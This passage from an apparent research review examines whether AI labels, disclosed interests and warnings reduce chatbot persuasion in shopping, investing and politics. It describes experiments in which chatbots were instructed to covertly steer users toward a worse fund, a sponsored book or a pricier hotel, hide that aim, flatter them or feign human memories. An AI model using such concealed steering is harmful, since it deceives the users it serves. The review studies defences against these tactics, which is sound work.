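| Bayesian reasoning | No effect unless it changes the perceived chance of payment | Partial correction, and some wasted honest advice | Large correction |
| Persuasion knowledge | Little effect | Some effect if people remember it during the chat | Large effect, because it names the motive |
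| Counterarguing | Little effect | Some effect if people expect an attempt to persuade them and have arguments to use | Larger effect if people know the subject and have time to prepare |
| Reactance | Little effect | Some resistance if people feel pressured | Strong resistance and anger, even on unfamiliar subjects |
| Inoculation | Little effect | Weak effect | Weak effect unless people also practise answering the tactics |

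A sponsorship label should reduce the effect of praise for the labelled product. It may do less to counter criticism of the other products, because a shopper could dismiss the chatbot's praise for the sponsored book and still believe that the other four are slow. The chatbots in the e-book experiment often made the unsponsored books sound worse, so a notice that the chatbot will talk down the alternatives might protect shoppers better than a label beside one book.

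Measuring emotions can help tell the theories apart. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing persuasive intent increased persuasion knowledge and counterarguing but not anger, which fits those two accounts better than reactance.

Experiments may overstate how well disclosure works if they reveal more than a company would. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A notice that quotes a chatbot's secret instructions makes lying almost that obvious, and few companies would write one voluntarily.

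## Do labels, disclosed interests or their own suspicions protect buyers?

More realistically, a bank might tell customers that it earns more from some funds than from others. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether a similar disclosure weakens a chatbot's influence. In a survey they cite of 836 UK retail investors, 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest.

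Funds also let researchers measure harm, which is difficult with novels because nobody can say for certain whether a reader would have been happier with a different book. If two funds follow the same shares, anyone who picks the one with higher fees ends up with less money.

### Why one fund always pays less

Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. They first decided how many units to put into a fund each time, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two funds that followed the same invented share index. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

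The funds differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. The table shows what would be left of one payment if the index didn't move.

| Invested each period | Left in fund A | Left in fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | (40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.58 | (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 32.98 | A |
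| 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

A rise or fall in the index multiplies both funds' figures by the same number. Someone who invests 40 units each period therefore ends up with about 5% more from fund A, whatever happens to the market, while someone who invests 100 ends up with about 2% more from fund B. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units, so A is better below that amount and B above it. Appetite for risk makes no difference, because the funds rise and fall together.

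People found the choice hard. Without advice, 63.7% picked the better fund. Many seem to have just looked for the lower percentage fee, which was fund B's. When B was better, 87.7% chose correctly, but only 28.1% did when A was better.

### How far the chatbot moved people

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to. In the experiment, they told it to steer people subtly towards a randomly chosen fund, never to admit to doing so, and to answer in no more than three short sentences.

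The researchers compared 300 people who had no advice with three groups of 600:

- The first group talked to a chatbot with no stated owner, and nobody told them that it was promoting a fund.
- The second group read that the chatbot came from their bank. They also read that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose.
- The third group got advice from another participant, who earned a £2.50 commission if they chose a particular fund. They also knew that the adviser's bonus depended on their choice.

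A smaller group of 200 talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers, on the same terms as the third group.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
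| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The second effect was slightly larger, so people who used this chatbot did slightly worse on average than people who had no advice. A real bank would probably not promote good and bad funds equally often.

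People most often sent only one message, so many of them made up their minds after a single short reply.

The researchers ran the groups one after another on different days instead of assigning people to them at random. The groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region, but adjusting for this changed the results only a little. The researchers did randomize which fund each chatbot promoted, so the gap between 87.2% and 34.4% doesn't depend on the groups being alike.

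People may have had too little reason to check the chatbot's claims, because choosing the worse fund cost them on average only about 4p if they invested 40 units and about 6p if they invested 100. A saver choosing a pension fund has far more to lose, since a small difference in annual fees adds up over 30 years.

### Why the disclosure made no detectable difference

Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot. But when it promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of people chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the chatbot with no stated owner. The difference is 0.8 points (standard error 4.0, 95% interval about −7 to 9). The original effect was 29.3 points, so the disclosure removed an estimated 3% of it and could have removed as much as 29%. The disclosure may therefore have helped a little, but it is very unlikely to have halved the effect.

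The disclosure might have worked better without the bank's name. People may assume that a bank knows about funds, and that authority could have cancelled out any suspicion the disclosure caused. We can't tell from this experiment, because everyone who read that the chatbot came from a bank also read about the bonus. Researchers would need two more groups, one shown only the bank's name and one shown only the disclosure.

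The bank's name may have added authority in one case. Among people for whom fund A was better, 85.6% chose it when the bank's chatbot promoted it, compared with 74.4% when the other chatbot did. But the bank's chatbot had no similar advantage when promoting the worse fund to these people, or among people for whom fund B was better. With several such comparisons, one gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

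The disclosure was also vague. It didn't tell people which fund earned the bonus or that the chatbot was trying to sell that fund, so it fell short of an intent disclosure. Some people could have assumed that the bank earned more when its customers did well. People read about the bonus in the instructions, before they had seen either fund's exact fees. The researchers then checked that people understood the savings plan but didn't ask about the bonus, so we don't know how many remembered it when they talked to the chatbot.

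An investor who distrusted the chatbot could have ignored its recommendation without knowing which fund earned the bonus, but ignoring an argument is harder. The chatbot cited fees as a reason to prefer one fund in about 91% of its conversations. "Fund B has the lower management fee" is true even when a chatbot with a hidden aim writes it, so a distrustful investor might still find it convincing unless she works out that the other fee matters more for the amount she is investing. The same problem may limit how well sponsorship labels work. They did little to reduce persuasion in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

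### Paid advisers and people's own knowledge

The bank's chatbot influenced investors more than ordinary participants acting as advisers did, although both groups of investors knew about a financial interest. When the advisers promoted the better fund, the share of investors who chose it was 9.9 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the human advisers. When they promoted the worse fund, the share who made the wrong choice was 13.6 points higher with the chatbot.

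Professionals came closer to matching the chatbots' persuasiveness. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of people still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined. This difference could be due to chance, and the comparison is imprecise because professionals had only about 100 conversations promoting each fund.

It's not clear why the chatbot did better. People sent it about as many messages as they sent human advisers, and it used broadly similar arguments. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers' averaged 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2 in one analysis, but 6.3 points remained in another that also adjusted for features of the language.

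GPT-5 mini rated advice it had written, so it might have preferred its own style. The researchers got similar results with another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But people may also trust advice more when they know it comes from an AI. Researchers could test this by showing people identical advice and varying only whether they say a person or an AI wrote it.

The researchers also doubt that financial knowledge is enough to protect people. Among those for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted fund A. Many of those who chose B without advice may have done so only because its percentage fee was lower, since most people without advice also chose B when it was the worse fund. The chatbots may therefore have talked people out of a rule of thumb that happened to give the right answer, rather than an informed judgement.

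A short test of financial knowledge gives more direct evidence. Among people whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, those who answered one more of the four questions correctly were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund. Knowledge may help somewhat, although people who do well on such tests probably differ in other ways too.

People were slightly less satisfied with bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot with no stated owner 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot averaged 3.98 and 3.76. Some people may have sensed that something was wrong, but on average they were still fairly satisfied with advice that was costing them money.

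### Noticing the steering and still following it

In the two-product experiment by Werner and colleagues, most people said they had noticed the steering, but it still affected their choices. The 528 British participants had ten minutes to ask a chatbot about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The instructions said that the chatbot represented a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others. Like the bank's disclosure, this revealed an interest but not which product it favoured. Everyone read the disclosure, so we can't tell whether it reduced the effect.

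One conversation shows how the steering could pass for good advice. A participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The chatbot, which was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, but asked whether it wouldn't be exciting to try something new. When the participant agreed, the chatbot recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a good match for their "adventurous spirit", and the participant thanked it for its help. The chatbot said nothing false about either book, but it presented *Norwegian Wood*'s difference from what the participant liked as a reason to choose it.

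When asked after choosing, 96% of the people who had noticed the steering named the right book. The steering worked better on people who hadn't noticed it, but the difference could have been due to chance, so noticing may have given no protection.

This result is less conclusive because people were asked about the steering only after they had chosen a book. They could win £2 for answering correctly, so some may have looked back over the conversation and spotted the steering only then, too late to affect their choice. Researchers in the e-book experiment also asked about bias after people had chosen. To find out whether noticing protects people, researchers would need to know whether people noticed the steering before they chose, without making them suspicious.

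Even people who noticed in time may have had little reason to resist, because both books were by the same author and had similar prices and ratings.

### Mistaking manipulation for ordinary help

Some people notice a chatbot's manipulative tactic and think it is being kind. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about 11 pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair used a manipulative tactic, and the other answered the same request without it. The interviewers didn't tell participants this, but asked whether anything in the replies felt manipulative or deceptive.

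In one pair, a user asked which colour of light would help them fall asleep. Both replies recommended warm colours, but one offered help with the settings on the user's lights, while the other listed lamps for sale with their prices. Of the 34 people, 31 recognised the sales pitch. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery as manipulative, and 19 recognised the tactic of drawing out a conversation with needlessly long replies. People who rated their own understanding of AI highly were not consistently better at recognising the tactics.

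On average, people recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics. The paper also gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, which would be about nine of the 11, but the lower figure fits the results for the individual tactics better.

People were most likely to object when a reply broke an obvious rule, pushed a product or wasted their time. They tended to accept tactics that resembled a chatbot's usual politeness. One participant noticed that a chatbot had praised a user for stopping their medication, but took the praise for emotional support and called it "heart-warming".

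In the e-book experiment, by contrast, only 22.3% of people reported bias when an unlabelled chatbot promoted books. The sales pitch for lamps was probably much easier to spot because the interviewees could compare it with an honest reply to the same question, whereas a shopper sees only one version. The interviewees were also all under 30, often studied computing or design, and had no task except judging the replies. Their results suggest what people can recognise under good conditions rather than what they usually notice.

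Recognising a tactic didn't always make people object to it. In interviews, Shi and colleagues found that most people resisted tactics they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred replies they found comforting, convenient or entertaining. The interviews recorded what people said they would do, so they can't show how often people would have followed the advice.

### Warnings at the moment of steering

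Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite Werner and colleagues' result as a sign that recognising manipulation may not be enough to resist it. They built a separate program that monitors a user's conversation with a chatbot. When the program detects a manipulative reply, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks. The program then names the suspected tactic and asks a question meant to make the user reconsider, but leaves the decision to them.

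The researchers tested the program with 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation about social media. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, had instructions to manipulate them at ten set points. It might flatter them, favour one of two options, claim to have human memories, raise a topic they hadn't asked about, or suggest something harmful, such as sharing clients' names. After each attempt, people could follow its suggestion or not.

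In the clearest test involving shoppers, people chose between two real hotels. The chatbot warmly described one as a boutique gem and described the other in one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings, which people could look up.

Each of the five groups had only 30 people. One group had no help. Two read a briefing about the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two saw warnings during the conversation, which one group could dismiss and the other had to reply to in writing before continuing. Anyone could click a flag beside a message that seemed manipulative.

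| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all five groups, 80% of people flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. The dismissible warnings still reduced the share of manipulative suggestions that people followed by 18 percentage points, the only significant reduction after correction for multiple comparisons. In the hotel test, half of the people without help (15) chose the worse, more expensive hotel, compared with 13% (four) of those who saw dismissible warnings.

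Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that warnings would work best when people had to reply to them. They suggest that writing a reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, or led people to justify a choice they already favoured. But they didn't measure attention or reasoning, and the effects of the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly.

The briefings may have helped too. People who read one followed suggestions about 12 points less often than people who had no help, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The difference between the briefings and the dismissible warnings was only about 6 points. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether a warning during the conversation works better than a briefing beforehand. Even the 18-point reduction is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 8 to 28 points.

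We also can't calculate the share removed, because the 71.7% includes people who would have accepted a suggestion without any manipulation, such as those who liked the sound of a museum. The experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so we don't know how many of these people there were.

The program also raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed only about one of the ten planned manipulations, but it gave an average of four warnings about replies that the researchers had intended to be honest. People therefore saw nearly 13 warnings in 28 replies. Such frequent warnings could put people off a chatbot's suggestions in general, including the good ones. Participants' choices after honest replies could have shown whether this happened, but the researchers don't report those results.

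Following the chatbot's suggestions had no real consequences, since nobody paid for a hotel or had to stay in one. People might check more carefully when spending their own money, in which case a warning would help them less. They might also get used to the warning after a week.

### Noticing and resisting are different

People can notice steering without resisting it, as the book buyers and participants in the AI Watchdog experiment show. Participants in that experiment flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories or feelings more often than any other tactic, in 14% of cases, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with those claims. These figures combine all participants, so they don't show whether the people who flagged a claim also followed the suggestion. A person might also recognise that a chatbot's claim to have smelled fresh bread is false and still want to visit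 the bakery it recommends.

There is weaker evidence that people can resist manipulation without noticing it. People who saw the dismissible warnings followed fewer suggestions than people who had no help, but flagged hardly any more messages. They later rated the amount of manipulation at an average of 3.1 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the 3.5 given by people without help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

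But the warnings had already pointed out the manipulation. Someone who sees a dog bark, reads that a reply may favour one brand and then picks the other hotel has little reason to flag the message too. The low score for manipulation afterwards is harder to explain this way. Perhaps people thought the warnings had dealt with the problem, or the false alarms made them take the warnings less seriously. With such small groups, the difference could also be chance.

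The people who are good at noticing manipulation may not be the ones who are good at resisting it. In the same experiment, people who were better at telling real news from false flagged slightly more messages, but were not significantly less likely to follow the chatbot's suggestions. People who trusted AI more followed more of its suggestions and reported less manipulation. The researchers measured trust at the end, so a smooth conversation may have increased people's trust, rather than trust making the conversation smoother.

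Whether people can act on a suspicion probably depends on what they are buying. A traveller who suspects that a chatbot is favouring one hotel can compare prices and ratings in a minute. An investor who suspects a bank's chatbot still has to work out which fee matters more, and without advice more than a third of people get this wrong. With a novel, there may be no better choice to find. This could explain why warnings worked so well in the hotel test while the bank's disclosure did so little, although the two notices also differed in timing and wording. Researchers could test this by giving the investors a simple fee calculator along with the disclosure. If more of them then rejected the worse fund, the problem would have been that the advice was hard to check, rather than that they didn't suspect it.

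## Does a warning before a political conversation weaken it?

Older research on speeches and printed messages suggests that warnings work best on people who already have a view to defend. Warnings should therefore work better in conversations about politics than in those about shopping. The political experiments are larger than most of those with shoppers, and their results range from no detectable effect to half as much persuasion. Much seems to depend on what people learn from the warning.

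### Labels that only identify an AI

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI model wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

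The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, with an interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. The label could therefore have removed at most about 18% of the effect. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. It must have been news to many of them, since only 31% of the unlabelled group guessed that an AI had written the message. However, the label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

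Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with conversations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a belief they held, either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. In comments afterwards, though, 21% of the people told they were talking to an expert suspected an AI, 45% clearly described a human, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

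Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human. On these figures, telling people the truth about the chatbot would remove 43% of its effect. But the researchers left out 87 people who doubted their partner was human, and didn't remove similarly suspicious people from the AI group. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, so the true gap could be smaller. The people left out resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but this doesn't show they were equally suspicious.

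Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about who is talking when the subject is their health, or may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Either way, their result is about people who would otherwise believe they were talking to a human, whereas someone who opens a chatbot already knows it's an AI.

Labels seem to reduce belief in AI-generated images more than in AI-written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a flood in an AI-generated photograph may not have happened, while an argument about college sport can be equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it.

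### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an identity label with a much fuller disclosure. They ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began requiring that people be told when they are talking to an AI. Each of the 1,500 UK participants talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, in a conversation the researchers described as campaign outreach. They chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found fairly large persuasion effects, and gave the chatbot that team's most persuasive instructions, which told it to rely on facts and evidence.

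The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was the same for everyone and had no information about which notice a person had seen:

- The control group saw no notice.
- The label group saw a card explaining that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- The disclosure group saw the same card with more information. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion without admitting it. It also quoted those instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions. The banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

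| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| Identity label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The identity label made no meaningful difference to persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, because a non-significant result wouldn't have been enough to establish this. They set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction before collecting data. They then ran one test to rule out a fall in persuasion of 3.7 points or more and another to rule out a rise of that size.

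Passing both tests at the 5% level means having a 90% confidence interval entirely between −3.7 and 3.7 points. After adjustment for people's starting views, the label's estimated effect was a rise of 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1, so it easily passed both tests. This result is much firmer than the one for sponsorship labels in the e-book experiment.

People noticed the label (97.8% remembered it), but it gave them little new information. Even in the control group, 98% knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

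The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by about half, or 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.2), compared with no notice. One in five people in this group didn't correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. If it affected only those who recalled it correctly, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points compared with the label alone.

These shifts are changes from before the chat to after it, and everyone had a persuasive chat, so part of each shift may not be due to persuasion. The gap between the groups still shows the effect of the disclosure, but the percentage by which it reduced persuasion is less certain. For example, if 2 of the 12.6 points would have appeared without any persuasion, the disclosure removed 59% of the persuasion effect rather than 50%.

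### Why the disclosure may have worked

People who saw the disclosure seem to have argued back more. On a seven-point scale, they rated themselves 0.49 points higher than people who saw only the label on how much they had looked for flaws and thought of objections. They were also twice as likely to use phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat. They sent slightly more messages than the control group and didn't end the conversation sooner.

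This fits the theory that warnings work by prompting counterarguments, but doesn't prove it. The researchers asked about counterarguing after people had given their final opinion, so people who stayed unconvinced for some other reason may have remembered arguing back more than they did.

We also can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered. People learned together that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, which position it favoured, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. The instruction to hide its goal may have been important, since people might distrust a chatbot that conceals its purpose more than one that openly argues for a policy. To find out, researchers would have to give different groups different parts of the card.

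### A general warning

A warning may not need to identify a particular chatbot's goals. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. The warning added that models can have goals other than giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

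The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Afterwards they rated four statements about housing and chose which of two organisations with different views on development should get a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The chatbots argued against people's existing views, or for a randomly chosen side if people were near the middle of the scale.

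The general warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the first experiment (interval 0.7 to 2.9) and by 3.2 points in the second (interval about 0 to 6.5). In the second experiment, another group saw the same warning plus a sentence revealing which side the chatbot would argue for. This reduced the shift by 3.5 points, about as much as the general warning alone.

Combining all the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings removed 48.1% of the shift (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone removed an estimated 45.9%.

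However, the percentage depends on how the results are combined. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, which is only about 24% of the average shift without a warning (8.4 points). The two percentages can differ this much because the size of the shift varied widely between topics. For example, if a warning cut one shift from 4 points to 2 and another from 16 to 14, the average of the two percentage reductions would be 31%, but the total shift would fall by only 20%.

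Orchinik and Rand preferred percentages because the shifts varied so much. This is sensible, but the method may exaggerate the warning's effect. The second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning. If the unwarned people on one topic happened to move a lot, the warning would look more effective on that topic, and the method would also give that topic more weight.

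Another problem works in the opposite direction. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one when asked again, and the chatbots mostly argued against people's starting views. Part of the 8.4 points was therefore probably this drift rather than persuasion, and a warning wouldn't reduce it. "About half" may well be right, but the true figure could be quite a bit lower or higher.

The warnings apparently made people more careful in the conversation, but didn't noticeably reduce their trust in AI generally. On a 100-point scale, trust fell 0.8 points more with the warnings than without them, with an interval from 2.4 points more to 0.7 points less.

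### Whether naming the aim adds anything

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly what the chatbot was trying to achieve, which removed about half of the shift. Orchinik and Rand removed a similar share with a warning that applied to any chatbot, and found no further benefit from naming the side the chatbot would take. Perhaps people only need a reminder that an AI may be trying to persuade them. If so, the long disclosure in the UK experiment worked because it included that reminder, and most of the other details on the card were unnecessary.

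It's also possible that details help but Orchinik and Rand's second experiment was too small to show it. Their figures imply a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 3 points around the small difference between the two warnings, so naming the side could have removed about 3 points on top of the roughly 3 that the general warning removed. The sentence naming the side also revealed less than the UK card, since it didn't quote the instructions or mention that the chatbot would hide its goal.

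Comparing the two sets of results can't settle the question, because the countries, models, topics and timing of the notices all differed. An experiment could if it used one chatbot and one set of topics, and randomly assigned people to see no notice, the general warning, the chatbot's aim, or both its aim and its instructions. If opinions varied as much as they did in the UK experiment, each group would need about 1,500 people, as many as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

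Naming what the chatbot is promoting might make a warning more useful in shopping, even if it adds nothing in politics. Someone who supports the death penalty will notice within a message or two that the chatbot is arguing against it, but a shopper comparing five novels may not know which one the chatbot has instructions to sell. Naming the product would tell her something she couldn't easily work out herself.

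### Weaker evidence on disclosure

Some research suggests that warnings do little when an AI writing assistant, which offers words as people type, favours one side of an issue. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) cite *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that AI can still influence people when a label warns of possible bias. One possible explanation is that people who accept a suggested phrase are making the argument themselves, so they have no opponent to argue with.

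In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of disclosure. Each of their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to adapt its tone. Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals.

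People rated the chatbot as less persuasive after the disclosure, but their opinions moved towards its side about as much as before. This comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure on the chatbot's influence. People couldn't go back to not knowing, so the disclosure always came at the same point, and the conversations after it were also later ones. By then, people may have been more tired, more used to the chatbot or discussing topics they cared about less.

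Wei and colleagues checked whether the ratings had fallen gradually, as they might if people were getting tired. The average rose from 2.8 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale over the first two conversations, dropped to 2.0 straight after the disclosure, and then stayed about the same. This makes tiredness a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out some other change at the midpoint. Giving the disclosure to a randomly chosen half of the participants at the start would have avoided this problem.

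With 24 people, the study could also have missed a real change in how far opinions moved. People could already see that the chatbot was arguing against them. The disclosure added that it had access to body signals such as their heart rate, which gave them no obvious way to resist its arguments. One participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

### Accurate arguments lose force too

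Warnings can also make people resist a chatbot that is telling the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six subjects, for example by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone.

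Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens:

- The control group saw a blank screen.
- A second group read that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than the final word.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed.
- A fourth group read a similar claim, along with facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, to that party.

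Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read about the training data and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The warnings of political bias therefore reduced the correction by 23% and 28%. Among people who had agreed strongly with a misconception, 34.4% of the control group completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of the group that read about Altman.

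People in that last group wrote and argued more, but weren't noticeably more dismissive. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and their trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Telling people that a particular chatbot favours the other side may damage trust more than the general warning Orchinik and Rand used.

The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, though they had read opposite claims about the same chatbot. The researchers used only facts about Altman, who has donated to politicians on both sides, and selected the ones that would make each person suspicious. A warning can therefore mislead people with true statements, just as a chatbot can. A politician who wanted people to ignore an accurate fact-check could use such a warning.

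The general warning about bias, which the second group received, had almost no effect. It removed about 2% of the correction, according to figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). The table compares this with the other notices. The ranges in the first three rows and the last row are rough calculations that treat the shift without a notice as exact.

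| Notice | Experiment | Share removed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a written message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected | Up to 18% |
| AI label in a chat | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected | Up to 19% |
| Warning that AI may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2% | Up to 17% |
| Claim that the training data favour the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% | 9% to 35% |
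| Similar claim, with facts about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Warning that people can prompt AI to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% | 33% to 58% |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% | 35% to 73% |

Both of the general warnings mentioned bias, but only Orchinik and Rand's mentioned motives and manipulation. This may be why it worked and the other didn't, as persuasion knowledge theory would predict. People may hear "AI can be biased" as a routine disclaimer about mistakes, but learning that someone may be using the AI to persuade them gives them a reason to look for tricks. However, the two warnings were tested in different experiments, and it may also be easier to resist a one-sided case on a disputed question than an accurate explanation of why rent control has drawbacks.

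Training people to understand AI may have the same drawback as warning them. Fan and colleagues had 141 Americans play the part of a language model going through its training, in a tutorial of about 15 minutes that included examples of persuasion and manipulation. Another 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or recommended a hotel. They were told to treat the payments as real but knew no money would change hands.

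The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which means that if half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The interval around that estimate runs from 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be tiny. Trained people were persuaded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have made people generally resistant rather than better at telling good requests from bad ones. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were no less likely to be persuaded.

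*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted labelled news headlines even when they were true. Gallegos and colleagues found that people didn't think the policy messages were less accurate when they were labelled, perhaps because a full message, unlike a headline, gives readers arguments to judge.

Whether a general warning does more good than harm therefore depends on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose that accurate and misleading conversations each move people by 10 points, and that a warning halves both effects. If 90 of every 100 conversations are accurate, the warning prevents 50 points of misleading persuasion but also 450 points of accurate persuasion. A mistaken change of opinion may matter more than a missed correction, but it would have to matter nine times as much for the warning to do as much good as harm.

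Showing a notice only when someone has told the chatbot to persuade would avoid most of this loss, but it would still hurt honest campaigns. In the UK experiment, the full disclosure made people see the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support for policies, and a health department that disclosed its aim could face the same reaction.

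An ideal warning would protect people from misleading arguments without making accurate ones less persuasive. None of these experiments gave the same warning to people talking to an honest chatbot and to people talking to a misleading one, so we don't know whether any of the warnings come close to doing this. Orchinik and Rand's result for trust is mildly encouraging, but someone can trust AI as much as before and still reject an accurate argument.

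## Do warnings protect people from a chatbot that agrees with them?

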